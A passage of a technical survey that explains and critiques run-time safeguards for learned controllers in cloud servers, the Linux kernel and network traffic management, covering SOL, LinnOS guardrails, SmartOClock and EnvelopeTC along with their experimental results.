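SOL's overclocking agent, SmartOverclock, uses trial and error to learn when a higher speed is worthwhile. At the end of each one-second learning epoch, it sets a virtual machine's processor cores to 1.5 (the normal setting), 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz. To keep learning, it picks a frequency at random 10% of the time.

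The agent uses instructions completed per second to measure whether a program benefits from a higher frequency. Wang, Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. A program that only checks repeatedly whether a file has arrived would complete more instructions per second at a higher frequency without getting any more work done.

The agent's input check rejects physically impossible readings. For example, if a core runs at 2.3 gigahertz and can complete at most four instructions per cycle, any reading above 9.2 billion instructions per second must be wrong. The model assessment compares the benefit of overclocking with the benefit the agent would expect at the normal frequency. If the average difference over the last ten epochs is too low, the agent returns to 1.5 gigahertz, except during its random experiments.

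The outcome check uses the share of processor cycles that do useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / all cycles

In a stalled cycle, the core is active but waiting, for instance for data from memory. If a core is active for 700 out of 1,000 cycles and stalled for 300 of those 700, α is 0.4. The agent takes the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds, the value that only the highest 10% of readings exceed. If that value is below a threshold, the agent restores the normal frequency.

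Suppose a virtual machine finishes a batch of work at 2.3 gigahertz just as the Model stops responding for 30 seconds. The virtual machine is idle, so the high frequency only wastes power. After five seconds without a valid prediction, the Actuator sets the frequency to 1.5 gigahertz. An agent that had to wait for the Model would have kept the frequency at 2.3 gigahertz for the full 30 seconds.

The outcome check would have reacted much later. The 90th percentile stays high as long as more than a tenth of the readings from the past 100 seconds are high. If the virtual machine was busy for that whole period and α drops as soon as it becomes idle, the check takes about 90 seconds to stop overclocking. By then the Model would have been working again for a minute. When activity resumes, the check allows overclocking again after about ten seconds of high readings.

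Wang, Berger and colleagues tested this failure with a program that received a new batch of work every 100 seconds. If each batch took more than about ten seconds to process, the outcome check could not have helped, because the past 100 seconds would always have contained enough high readings.

### Results for the overclocking agent

The group first tested the agent without any failures, on three workloads. One processed batches of calculations and was idle between them, another was a busy data store that always benefited from higher speed, and the third spent most of its time waiting for a disk. The agent overclocked the first when it was busy and the second most of the time. It kept the third at the normal frequency except during its random experiments.

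The introduction to the SOL paper reports up to 41% better performance and 2.25 times less power than a static overclocking baseline. The 41% is probably a gain over the normal 1.5 gigahertz. It can't be a gain over a constant 2.3 gigahertz, because the agent was slower than that setting on both workloads that needed speed. On the batch workload, running constantly at 2.3 gigahertz was 13% faster than using the agent but used twice as much power.

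The agent was slower partly because of its random experiments and partly because it needs repeated observations to detect a change in the workload. Both delays come from learning, not from the safeguards.

Wang, Berger and colleagues then caused failures deliberately and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard.

| Injected failure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
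|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings outside the possible range | 17% lower performance | No loss of performance |
| Model always chooses the highest frequency, disk-bound workload | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Model stops for 30 seconds as the workload becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

In the first result, one bad reading in twenty was enough to spoil the learning program's decisions. If too many readings are invalid, the Model can't make a prediction, and the Actuator returns to the normal frequency after its maximum wait.

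In the second test, the broken agent used 268% more power than a working one, or almost four times as much. The remaining 18% probably includes power wasted before the model assessment reacted, because the assessment averages over ten epochs.

The same broken model did no damage on the data store, which benefited from the highest frequency anyway. Good results on one workload therefore don't show that an agent is working properly. If the data store had become idle, the fault would have immediately started wasting power.

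### Three agents on different timescales

Of SOL's other two agents, one lends out unused processor cores and the other moves data between fast and slow memory. Their developers had to choose very different intervals for running the same functions.

| Agent | Learning epoch | Maximum wait for a prediction | Data used by the outcome check | Response to a failed outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
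| Overclocking | 1 second | 5 seconds | Useful processor cycles over 100 seconds | Normal frequency |
| Core harvesting | 25 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | Waiting times in two successive half-seconds | Return all borrowed cores |
| Memory | 38.4 seconds | No immediate action needed | Use of slow memory over the last epoch | Move the busiest data back to fast memory |

The outcome check covers 100 epochs for the overclocking agent, 40 for the core harvesting agent and one for the memory agent. A check that covers more epochs is less likely to be triggered by random variation, but the agent can make more bad decisions before the check responds.

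### Lending out idle cores

Customers often rent more processor cores than they usually need. Wang, Arya and colleagues (2021), in *SmartHarvest*, built an agent that lends these idle cores to a low-priority virtual machine for work that isn't urgent. The customers may need their cores back at any moment. Wang, Berger and colleagues later rebuilt the agent in SOL.

The agent counts the busy cores every 50 microseconds. After 25 milliseconds, it predicts the most cores the owners will need at once in the next 25 milliseconds. It lends out the rest, so the owners have idle cores in reserve whenever they use fewer than predicted. The agent adjusts this safety margin about 30 to 40 times a second.

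Predicting too few cores does more harm than predicting too many, so training penalizes it more heavily. The penalty is the prediction's distance from the correct number, plus the owners' total number of cores if the prediction was too low. Suppose the owners have ten cores and need four. A prediction of six gets a penalty of 2, while a prediction of three gets 1 + 10 = 11. The agent therefore learns to predict slightly too many.

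A reserve is necessary even with frequent measurements, because returning a core can take up to 10 milliseconds on an unmodified system. The original agent stops the current epoch as soon as it finds all the owners' available cores busy. For the next epoch, it gives them one more core than their highest use in the past second, up to the number they rent. The owners' programs may have to wait until the change takes effect.

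Wang, Arya and colleagues also included an outcome check that measures how long the owners' programs wait for a core. When enough cores are free, 99% of waits are shorter than 6 microseconds. If at least 1% of waits exceed 50 microseconds in two successive half-second periods, the agent returns all the cores and stops lending for ten seconds. The check therefore needs about a second to confirm a problem, which is a long time for a service that normally answers in less than a millisecond.

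The SOL version adds a model assessment that measures how often the agent's predictions leave the owners without a free core. The original had other safeguards but not this one. With all of SOL's safeguards, the program has 1,990 lines of code, compared with 1,900 for the original, though line counts don't measure the work of choosing the thresholds.

The input check discards measurements from periods when the owners' cores were all busy, because these can mislead the agent in a way that a range check would miss. If the owners have access to four cores and use all four, the measurement doesn't show whether they needed four or eight. If the agent records four as the number needed, it learns to predict too few, which makes the same situation more likely to happen again.

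Wang, Berger and colleagues tested the SOL version with an image-recognition service and a translation service. They measured the 99th-percentile response time, within which 99% of requests receive an answer.

- Without the input check, this response time rose by as much as 40%. With it, the increase was well below 10%, the limit that SmartHarvest's developers had considered acceptable.
- When the model consistently predicted too few cores, the model assessment reduced the effect on the services by up to a factor of four. The agent lent out fewer cores as a result.
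- When the Model stopped for one second just as a service became busier, an agent that waited for it increased the response time by up to 30%. With SOL's separate loops, the increase was up to three times smaller.

In the last test, the Actuator had no better information than the waiting agent, but it returned the cores after 100 milliseconds because that is safe whatever the service is doing.

### Moving data to slower memory

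The memory agent, SmartMemory, runs on servers that have a small amount of fast memory and a larger amount of cheaper, slower memory. It tries to identify the data that programs use most and keep it in the fast memory.

The agent finds out which data a program uses by scanning markers that the processor sets when the program reads or writes a piece of memory. Clearing a marker forces the processor to look up that piece's address again, which slows the program down. The agent therefore learns how often to scan each 2-megabyte block, from every 300 milliseconds to every 9.6 seconds. An epoch lasts 38.4 seconds, four times the longest interval between scans.

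At the end of each epoch, the agent finds the smallest set of blocks that accounts for 80% of memory accesses and keeps it in fast memory. The requirement is also that at least 80% of accesses go to fast memory, so there is almost no safety margin, and even a small change in the program's behaviour can violate the requirement.

The model assessment scans a random 10% of the blocks at the highest rate and calculates what share of accesses the agent's chosen rates would have missed. If that share is more than 25%, the agent switches to a default rule that moves only the coldest 5% of blocks to slow memory. If more than 20% of accesses went to slow memory in the last epoch, the outcome check moves as many as 100 of the busiest blocks back out of slow memory.

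The agent doesn't have to respond immediately to a late prediction, because it can leave the data where it is. With a processor core, delay matters more because the owner might need the core within milliseconds. If the program's behaviour changes while the prediction is late, the outcome check has to correct the problem.

On three ordinary workloads, the agent reduced marker clearing by up to 48% compared with constant scanning at the highest rate. It also reduced the fast memory needed by 51% to 64%. Constant scanning at the lowest rate worked badly, and in the worst case the server met the 80% requirement only 9% of the time.

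The group then made a workload that was deliberately hard to learn, a program that ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80. The server met the requirement 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them. The safeguards therefore limited the harm, but the server still violated the requirement 10% of the time.

The same test gives the clearest evidence about the order of the checks. With only the outcome check, the server recovered immediately from isolated violations at about 250 and 500 seconds. After about 800 seconds, the model was inaccurate for several epochs in a row, and the outcome check took several minutes to correct the result. With the model assessment also active, the agent switched to its default rule and avoided that violation.

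### What the tests leave out

All the experiments ran on one server. Wang, Berger and colleagues justify this by pointing out that agents on different servers work independently. But servers in the same rack share a power supply. If many customers become busy at the same time, each server's agent may reasonably decide to overclock, and the servers together may then exceed the rack's power limit.

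The tests compared lower and higher processor speeds but never exceeded 2.3 gigahertz, which is below the processor's design limit of 2.6. None of the agent's three checks limits the total time spent overclocking. On the data store, which always benefits from higher speeds, all three checks could pass while the processor wore out early.

The researchers also chose which failures to test, and each closely matched a safeguard. Real failures may not match so closely. For example, a faulty counter could report wrong values that are within the permitted range. It might also make the outcome check unreliable, since the overclocking agent's checks all use processor counters. The tests delayed only the Model, so the results don't show what happens if the Actuator is late too.

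The paper also does not report how often the safeguards intervene unnecessarily over weeks of ordinary work, though its experiments show that the agents remain useful with the safeguards on.

### Later work on overclocking and idle cores

It is unclear whether Azure ever used SOL on customers' servers. Wang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (2022), presents SmartHarvest and SOL as parts of the same project. Hall, Sarma and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on SmartHarvest, later worked on lending idle cores between containers (packaged programs that share one operating system) in *Harvesting Spare CPU Resources in Container Systems*. Other researchers have since criticised SOL's interface, as the next section explains.

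Microsoft continued its work on overclocking with a different system, *SmartOClock* (Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues, 2024). Its design addresses several of the gaps in SOL's overclocking agent. The paper does not cite SOL, although the two papers share an author.

SmartOClock argues that measurements from outside a virtual machine don't reliably show whether a customer needs more speed. In its tests, some services still responded quickly enough when processor use was fairly high, while others became too slow when it was low. SmartOClock therefore lets customers specify when to overclock, such as when response times exceed a set limit or at a certain time of day. This gives the system better information, but customers have to provide it.

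SmartOClock also limits the total time spent overclocking. Stojkovic and colleagues used a model of processor wear in which a typical cloud processor ages only two and a half years in five years of service, because it is often idle. The other two and a half years of wear are available for overclocking, but overclocking a processor half the time would use up its five-year life in less than a year. The system therefore gives each server a weekly allowance of overclocking time and refuses further requests once the server has used it.

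For power, a central program divides each rack's limit among its servers, usually once a week, according to their past needs. Suppose a rack has a limit of 1,300 watts and two servers that normally use 400 and 300 watts, leaving 600 to divide. If the second server usually needs twice as much extra power for overclocking as the first, it gets 400 watts and the first gets 200. The first server's total budget is then 600 watts and the second's is 700. Each server enforces its own budget, so overclocking can continue even if the central program fails.

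The budgets come from past measurements and may be wrong, so a server can test whether its own is too strict. It raises the budget in small steps, such as 20 watts, and waits about 30 seconds after each. If the rack comes close to its limit, a monitor sends a warning and the server goes back a step. If the rack exceeds the limit, an emergency mechanism called power capping slows the servers down.

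Stojkovic and colleagues simulated these rules using records from Microsoft's data centres. The results below are for the racks with the highest power use. The last column compares each rule with an ideal central controller with constant access to the whole rack's power use.

| Rule | Overclocking requests granted successfully | Power-capping events relative to the ideal controller |
|---|---|---|
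| Grant every request | 55% | 118.6 times |
| Fixed budgets | 72% | 5.5 times |
| Budgets that servers can raise, no warnings | 81% | 27.4 times |
| Budgets that servers can raise, with warnings | 89% | 6.3 times |

Granting every overclocking request succeeded least often, because emergency slowdowns cancelled much of the overclocking. Letting servers raise their budgets helped, but without warnings it caused about five times as many slowdowns as fixed budgets. Adding warnings removed most of that increase. Warnings come before the rack reaches its limit, while emergency slowdowns come only afterwards, so the comparison supports SOL's use of early checks with evidence from a much larger set of servers.

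Stojkovic and colleagues also ran SmartOClock on 36 real servers and built a 56-server cluster for experiments with Microsoft's own services. At publication, the cluster did not yet coordinate power among its servers, so the evidence for the rack-wide rules came from the 36-server tests and the simulations.

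## A storage predictor in the Linux kernel: checks on a timer

SOL's overclocking agent makes one decision a second. In that time, the kernel, the part of an operating system that shares hardware among programs, may handle tens of thousands of storage requests. *LinnOS* (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network in the Linux kernel to make a prediction about every read request. Five years later, another group proposed a general way to supervise learned models in the kernel and used LinnOS as its example. Their supervisor checks the network once a second, much less often than the network makes predictions.

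### Predicting a slow read

A solid-state drive (SSD) usually completes a read request in well under a millisecond. Sometimes the request has to wait while the drive does internal maintenance that the kernel can't observe directly, such as reclaiming space from deleted data. Hao and colleagues found that such maintenance delayed between 1% and 25% of reads, depending on the drive and the workload.

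Large storage systems keep copies of the same data on several drives, so a program can read from another drive if the first one is slow. In a common method called hedging, the program sends a duplicate request to another drive once the first request has taken longer than, say, 95% of requests normally do. The program loses time while it waits, and the duplicates add to the load on the drives.

LinnOS makes its prediction before the request reaches the drive. If the network predicts a fast answer, LinnOS submits the request. Otherwise it revokes the request and returns an error code, and the program tries another copy of the data. When only one copy is left, the program sends the request without asking for a prediction, so the request always completes.

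The network's inputs are the number of requests waiting, how long each of the last four requests took, and how many were waiting when each of those four arrived. If recent requests were slow although few were waiting, the drive is probably busy internally. The network has 8,706 parameters and takes 4 to 6 microseconds per prediction. Larger networks were more accurate but too slow. The largest one the group tried improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on some workloads but took 1,670 microseconds longer.

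The network makes a false submit when it predicts a fast answer and the request turns out to be slow, and a false revoke when it rejects a request that the drive would have answered quickly. False submits do more harm because the request is stuck in the drive, while a falsely revoked request usually gets a quick answer from another copy after about 15 microseconds of extra work. Hao and colleagues therefore penalised false submits more heavily in training. This reduced false submits from 1.3–10.8% to 0.7–5.7%, but increased false revokes.

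LinnOS also keeps hedging as a backup for the remaining mistakes. When the false-submit rate is above 5%, it sends duplicates earlier. At 6%, for example, it sends one when a request has taken longer than 94% of requests normally do. In tests that replayed records from Microsoft's servers on arrays of three SSDs, average read times were 9.6% to 79.6% shorter than with hedging alone.

### Six properties and four actions

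Hedging protects LinnOS but would not help a learned model that allocates memory or processor time. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose a common way to write safeguards for all such models. They call each safeguard a guardrail. It consists of a property that should hold and one or more actions to take if it does not. There are six kinds of property:

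| What the guardrail checks | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | They resemble the training data | Detect a new workload unlike those in training |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A small measurement error should not reverse a decision |
| Outputs | They stay within legal bounds | Never allocate more memory than is available |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A model that chooses what to keep in a cache should do better than random choice |
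| Behaviour | The model saves more time than it takes | Compare prediction time with the gain in speed |
| Behaviour | The system stays fair and keeps working | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Conventional kernel rules can also violate the behavioural properties. For example, Linux sometimes takes hundreds of milliseconds to supply a program with a page of memory. Saxena and colleagues expect developers to hold learned models to a stricter standard, as people do with driverless cars.

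When a property fails, the guardrail can take four kinds of action:

- **Report** records the violation and the inputs that led to it.
- **Replace** switches to a known fallback, such as the kernel's existing rule.
- **Retrain** starts new training on more recent data. It runs separately, and the kernel has to prevent malicious programs from triggering it over and over.
- **Deprioritize** lowers the priority of other tasks or ends them to free resources, as Linux already does when it runs out of memory.

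Only replacing the model and deprioritizing tasks take effect immediately. Saxena and colleagues recommend deprioritizing only when falling back to the existing rule is not feasible, because ending a program is drastic. None of the four actions corrects an individual decision, whereas a steering supervisor does so by clipping the angle.

### A guardrail for LinnOS

The developer writes each property as a trigger, which determines when the check runs, and a rule, which is the condition to check. The trigger can be a timer, which runs the check at fixed intervals, or a function trigger, which runs it every time the kernel calls a chosen function, such as the learned model. Because the rule is separate from the trigger, the developer can change how often the check runs without rewriting the condition. A compiler would turn the finished guardrail into a monitor inside the kernel.

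The published example supervises LinnOS in four steps:

1. LinnOS keeps track of its false-submit rate and saves it in a store that all guardrails can read.
2. Once a second, the guardrail reads the rate.
3. If the rate is above 5%, the guardrail sets a stored value, "ml_enabled", to false.
4. LinnOS reads this value before it uses a prediction. If the value is false, the kernel goes back to its default behaviour.

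The guardrail takes only a few lines, but someone also has to change LinnOS so that it calculates the false-submit rate and acts on the stored value. The guardrail has no rule for turning the model on again, so an operator or another guardrail has to do that. A second guardrail couldn't wait for the false-submit rate to fall, because a model that is off makes no submissions to measure. The model would have to keep making predictions that LinnOS doesn't act on, or be turned back on after retraining.

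The 5% limit is also questionable. Hao and colleagues set the boundary between fast and slow reads separately for each drive, and it fell between the 72nd and 98th percentiles of response times. If the boundary is at the 80th percentile, about 20% of reads are slow when the kernel submits everything. A model with a 6% false-submit rate would then avoid most of the slow reads, but the guardrail would switch it off. LinnOS's own remedy, earlier hedging, keeps the model running.

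The rule also ignores false revokes, so a broken model that called every request slow would have a false-submit rate of zero and pass every check. Hao and colleagues point out that a live system cannot count false revokes, because a revoked request never reaches the drive. LinnOS could estimate them by submitting a small random share of the requests it would otherwise revoke, but some of those would be slow.

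A more direct rule would compare the model's performance with the default's. Saxena and colleagues described such a check, which would run every 10 seconds, in a talk on the proposal. It needs a current measurement of the default's performance, which the kernel could get by handling a small share of requests without the model.

### What the published result shows

Saxena and colleagues plot the moving average of response times for LinnOS with and without the guardrail. The two lines are similar until the guardrail switches the model off about halfway through. After that, the average is lower with the guardrail.

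This shows that the mechanism can work and that, in this run, the default was faster than a failing model, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The time axis has no units, so the plot doesn't show how long the model performed badly before the switch. The plot also has no line for the default policy running from the start, and the group does not describe the workload, the drives or the cause of the false submits. An average can also hide the occasional very slow reads that LinnOS was built to avoid. In their talk, Saxena and colleagues called their experiments preliminary.

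### How many decisions pass between checks

If a timer runs the check once a second and the model fails just after a check, a server handling 100,000 requests a second will use the model for 100,000 more decisions before the next one. In the busiest workload that Hao and colleagues replayed, that number would have been 13,000 at the average request rate and 31,000 at the peak.

Averaging adds more delay. The published rule does not define the period over which LinnOS calculates the false-submit rate. Suppose it is the last W seconds and the rate suddenly rises from p₀ to p₁. The average then takes

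t = W · (0.05 − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

seconds to reach the 5% limit, and up to another second may pass before the next check. With a 10-second average and an earlier rate of 1%, the delays are:

| New false-submit rate | Time until the average reaches 5% | Longest time until the model is off | Decisions made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 140,000 |
| 20% | 2.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 310,000 |
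| 6% | 8.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 900,000 |

The guardrail reacts fastest to the worst failures, which is useful, but even a model that is always wrong makes 140,000 decisions first.

At this request rate, there is little reason to wait so long. A tenth of a second contains 10,000 requests. If the true false-submit rate were 4% and the mistakes were independent, the measured rate would typically vary by only 0.2 percentage points, so it would rarely exceed 5% by chance. Real mistakes probably come in bursts, because a drive's housekeeping slows many requests together, so the average would need to cover a somewhat longer period. Reading one stored number ten times a second would add almost no overhead.

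A tenth of a second would be too short to average over on a quiet drive. The least busy workload in the LinnOS tests averaged 113 requests a second, or about 11 in a tenth of a second, so a single false submit would make the rate 9%. Averaging over a fixed number of requests would make more sense than averaging over a fixed time.

Switching the model off takes very little of the total delay. *AKTS* (2026) reports a method that switches between verified kernel policies in less than a microsecond. Its tests used an oracle, which knows in advance when to switch, so they leave out the time a real monitor needs to detect a problem. With a one-second timer, detection could take a million times as long as the switch.

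The delay is tolerable for LinnOS because a false submit only makes a read slower, and the data still arrives. If a model allocated memory that did not exist, its first bad decision could crash a program, and a check on a timer would come too late to prevent it, however short the interval.

### Checking at every call

The function trigger removes the wait for a timer but adds the time taken by the check to every call. The added time depends on the rule. Comparing an output with a fixed limit takes a tiny fraction of a microsecond. In their talk, Saxena and colleagues also proposed checking at every call whether a slightly different input would lead to a similar output, which means running the model at least twice. For LinnOS, this would raise the prediction time from about 6 microseconds to 12, on a read that takes an SSD about 80. At 100,000 requests a second, the predictions alone would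 use 1.2 seconds of processor time every second, which is more than one core can supply.

A developer could run this check on one call in a hundred instead. The added load would be about 1%, and a lasting fault would still show up within a small fraction of a second, but most decisions would go unchecked.

A check at every call would help less with false submits. The kernel can detect a slow request only afterwards, so the check can use only the results of earlier requests. It would remove the wait of up to a second for the timer, but not the delay from averaging.

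A check at every call is synchronous only if it can hold a decision back, even when a bad decision can be recognised at once. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) addresses this problem for security rules with a system called BPFence. Linux lets monitors attach at many points in the kernel, but they can block an operation at only some of these points and can only observe at the rest. BPFence separates the two kinds of point before a rule runs, so a developer cannot ask for a block where none is possible. Linux's built-in monitoring, added in version 6.0, responds to a violation only by writing a log message or halting the system. A rule on a learned model's outputs would need a point where the monitor can block, but the published guardrail grammar has no way to require one.

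### The criticism of SOL

Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL on two main grounds. Each safeguard belongs to a single learned agent, so it cannot express a requirement that several agents affect together, such as fair access to the processor. SOL also leaves much of the work to developers, who have to write the functions that assess an agent's performance.

The first criticism is sound, because SOL's outcome check can pause only its own agent, which is not enough when several agents together overload a shared power supply. A guardrail can monitor the whole system and act on any part of it, but it would still need a way to identify the right part. If three learned models affect how long programs wait for a processor, a rule about waiting time can detect a problem but not which model to replace.

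The second criticism applies to guardrails too. The LinnOS example is short because LinnOS itself calculates the false-submit rate. Saxena and colleagues expect that software could derive many rules, for instance from the reward a model was trained on, but they accept that writing others requires knowledge of the system. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs.

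The guardrail is also less independent than it looks because it relies on LinnOS for the measurement. If the code that updates the rate stops working, the store keeps the last value. A stale rate of 2% would pass every check, however badly the model performed. SOL protects against a similar fault by making its predictions expire. A guardrail could save the time of each update and reject old values. SOL also has more experimental support because its tests included deliberate failures.

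### Guardrails that set each other off

With several guardrails in one kernel, preventing one violation may cause another. Saxena and colleagues warn that the system could then oscillate between the two, and leave the problem to future work.

They do not give an example, but two of their illustrations could together produce one. Linux has a background task called kswapd that frees memory, partly by moving data to a drive. One guardrail lowers this task's priority when storage requests become slow. Another raises it when programs wait more than 2 milliseconds on average for new pages of memory. If both run once a second and the server is short of memory, the first guardrail slows kswapd, so storage speeds up but free memory runs out. The second then restores kswapd's priority, which makes the drive busy again and triggers the first, so the cycle repeats even though each guardrail works as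 its developer intended.

Longer averages or a minimum time between actions would slow the cycle but not end it. A developer could end it by ranking the guardrails, so that the one for memory overrides the one for storage, and accepting slow storage while memory is short. This works for two guardrails that someone has examined together, but ten guardrails make 45 pairs, and some conflicts may involve three or more guardrails. A rule like the heavy robot's, which requires progress towards a goal before each return, would be harder to apply here because an operating system has no single goal.

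Guardrails that control different things can still affect each other through a shared drive or shared memory, so giving each one its own outputs, as SOTER does with its modules, would not be enough to prevent interference. Conventional kernel rules already have this problem. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, a 2026 blog post from operating-systems researchers, describes one Linux rule that merges identical pages of memory and another that keeps pages close to the processor using them. The first is not coordinated with the second and may put a merged page in the wrong place, which slows programs down.

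### Results from 2026

The guardrail proposal is part of the Learning-Directed Operating System project (LDOS), in which four American universities are working towards an operating system built around learned models. The SIGOPS post lists guardrails among the components such a system needs. The project's 2026 results are mostly methods for preventing bad decisions before a model enters service. Canopy and Galileo use formal verification and mathematical models to give feedback during the training of controllers for network traffic and for services made up of many small programs. A third system, UNUM, gives several network controllers a shared description of current conditions, which may reduce conflicts between them.

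Better training does not remove the need for run-time checks. Saxena and colleagues argue that verification needs a model of the operating system, which is hard to build and may not match the real system's behavior. The recent publications featured on the LDOS website concern network protocols and memory, and none has guardrails in its title. A larger test of the 2025 proposal may exist elsewhere, but the main public evidence so far is the single LinnOS run.

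## Network traffic: a slow controller that sets ranges for a fast one

The guardrail for LinnOS switches a learned model off after its results have been bad for a while. A supervisor can also do its slow work beforehand by calculating a range of permitted commands and sending it to the learned controller. Checking a command against these stored limits then takes almost no time. Researchers have tried this on network traffic, where a central supervisor is too slow to check every decision.

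A computer that sends data over a network has to choose how fast to send, a task called congestion control. Sending too slowly wastes capacity. If the computer sends too fast, packets (small blocks of data) queue at the slowest link on the path, and the switch there drops packets once its memory is full. The sender can detect this only from acknowledgements that arrive, or fail to arrive, one round trip later. Suppose a sender fills a link of 100 megabits per second, the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, and the link suddenly loses half its capacity. Even if the sender reacts immediately, its correction reaches the link about 50 milliseconds after the change, when roughly 310 kilobytes, or 200 packets, have already queued.

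A program that manages a whole data centre is slower still, because it must first collect measurements from many switches. *EnvelopeTC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two levels. A conventional central controller, which has the customers' contracts and a map of the network, works over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Learned agents near the switches make a decision every 50 milliseconds. The central controller sends each agent its allowed operating range, called a "policy envelope".

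### What an envelope contains

Each envelope applies to one group of traffic, such as everything a customer sends along a certain path. It contains:

- the lowest and highest rate the agent may set for the group
- permission, or not, to move large flows to another path
- weights that determine how much the agent's objective depends on speed, delay, lost packets, broken service agreements and abrupt changes
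- a version number and a limit on how old the envelope may become

The lowest rate is the minimum m that the customer is guaranteed. On a congested link, the highest rate is

r_max = min{ d(1 + ρ), R, m + Hφ/Σφ }

Here d is the group's measured demand, ρ is an allowance for growth, R is the customer's contractual maximum, and φ is the group's priority. H is the capacity left to share out after the controller has set aside every group's minimum and a reserve, which is a fraction ε of the link's capacity C:

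H = (1 − ε)C − Σm

Suppose a link carries 10 gigabits per second and 10% is held in reserve, leaving 9. Group A is guaranteed 1 and group B 2, which leaves 6 to divide by priority. If B has twice A's priority, A may send up to 1 + 2 = 3 and B up to 2 + 4 = 6. The limits add up to 9, so the groups cannot overload the link while its capacity is at least 9. If A's measured demand is only 2 and the growth allowance is 20%, A's limit falls to 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

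If a path crosses several congested links, the agent gets the lowest of their limits. For example, a group limited to 3 on one link and 1.5 on the next may send at most 1.5.

The controller recalculates the envelopes regularly and also adjusts the weights. If the network repeatedly breaks a group's service agreement, for example, the controller raises the weight on delay. This changes the agent's objective without permitting any new action.

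### How the agent uses its range

At each interval the agent can raise or lower a group's rate limit by 10%, move the group up or down one of three priority levels, and start or stop rerouting its large flows. A small program clips the choice to the envelope before it takes effect. If A's rate limit is 2.8 and the agent raises it by 10%, the result would be 3.08, so the program sets it to 3, the maximum the envelope allows.

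The agents learn while in service, each using a decision tree that grows as new measurements arrive. While the tree is untrained or inaccurate, the agent tries two permitted actions one after the other on a small part of the traffic and records which worked better. Once the tree predicts these results well enough, the agent uses it to choose actions. If conditions change and the tree's accuracy drops, the agent goes back to testing. In the experiments, new agents finished their first round of testing within 400 milliseconds.

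### When a link changes after the envelope was issued

Suppose the controller has just issued the envelopes for A and B, and both groups are sending at their limits. Ten milliseconds later, the link loses half its capacity. The envelopes still permit 9 gigabits per second on a link that can carry only 5.

Both agents can detect the growing queue at their next reading, 50 milliseconds after the envelopes arrived. If they cut their rates by 10% at every interval, the total drops below 5 after six cuts, at 300 milliseconds. By then about 71 megabytes of excess data have reached the link, unless the senders have slowed down by themselves.

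A badly trained agent might not cut its rate. It would stay within its allowed range and keep overloading the link until the central controller detected the change and issued new limits. If that took half a second, the excess would reach 250 megabytes. Each command is checked synchronously, but the delay in stopping this failure depends on how fast the controller can update the limits.

The 10% reserve covers a loss of capacity only down to 9 gigabits per second. To guarantee safety if capacity suddenly halved, whatever the agents did, the controller would have to limit the groups to 5 gigabits per second in total, which would leave half the link empty nearly all the time. An increase in capacity is less of a problem, because the old limits only keep the agents slower than necessary until the next update.

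### Stale envelopes, overrides and rollback

An envelope becomes stale after 500 milliseconds without an update. The agent is then not allowed to start new reroutes, but it can still change rates and priorities within the last valid limits. Rerouting is riskier with old information because it can move congestion to a link that the agent does not monitor.

SOL's Actuator returns a server to a safe setting when its predictions expire. EnvelopeTC has no equivalent for rates, so the old maximum stays in force while the controller is down. If a link then loses capacity, the limits do not force the agents to slow down. A designer could fix this by lowering each maximum towards the guaranteed minimum as the envelope ages. In the example, the minimums add up to 3 gigabits per second, which the damaged link could still carry.

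After acting, agents also send logs of their actions to the controller, which can override an agent's choice or roll back a harmful one. The agent applies the instruction in its next cycle. Jia and colleagues do not specify how much harm triggers a rollback. A rollback restores the earlier settings but does not recover packets that a switch has already dropped. The controller cannot send an override while it is down.

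Agents that share a link can also work against each other, much as two kernel guardrails might. Here the central controller can resolve the conflict by putting one agent in charge of the link. In the tests, agents switched routes back and forth 4.3 times a second without this arbitration and 0.4 times a second with it.

### What EnvelopeTC achieved

Jia and colleagues tested EnvelopeTC on 1,024 rented cloud machines that imitated a data centre with 64 racks. With large flows, it used 84% of the capacity of the main links on average, compared with 62% for a fixed rule for dividing the traffic and about 71% for a central controller that updated the routes every 500 milliseconds. In a test with many delay-sensitive flows, violations of a 10-millisecond delay limit fell from 18.2% with fixed rate limits to 6.8% with EnvelopeTC. Each agent used about 2% of a processor.

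Much of the gain came from fast rerouting. Without it, average use of the main links fell from 84% to 76.3%, while removing rate changes lowered it by only 1.9 percentage points. During a controller outage, the agents therefore lose their most useful action first. Making decisions every 200 milliseconds instead of every 50 reduced link use by 4.7%.

These experiments do not show how much the envelopes reduced performance or how many failures they prevented, because none included a run of the same agents without envelopes. Jia and colleagues expect wider envelopes to allow faster recovery at higher risk, but they did not vary the width. They also stress that the test used software switches, so the results may not carry over to hardware.

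Their main safety theorem guarantees only that every action stays within the envelope, provided the agent has received the envelope and applies the clipping before it acts. They call this a "syntactic guarantee", and it does not imply that customers get the service they were promised. Two further theorems show that the tree learns which of the tested actions is better if conditions stay stable for long enough, and that after a change it can learn this again once conditions settle.

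### Orca: learning at the slow timescale

Orca, a congestion-control system that Abbasloo, Yen and Chao presented in 2020, reverses the roles by using a classical algorithm to control the sending rate at short intervals and a learned controller to adjust it at longer ones.

An algorithm that engineers understand therefore handles sudden losses of capacity. If the learned part set the rate four times too high, a classical rule that halves the rate after losses would correct it in about two round trips, unless the learned part raised the rate again. The classical algorithm corrects the mistake only after it happens, so it offers less protection than a hard limit.

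Orca's arrangement suits tasks where a known rule already handles fast changes reasonably well. EnvelopeTC's is more useful when learning improves the fast decisions, but it needs a central controller with current information about the network.

### ReGuard: a search for avoidable failures

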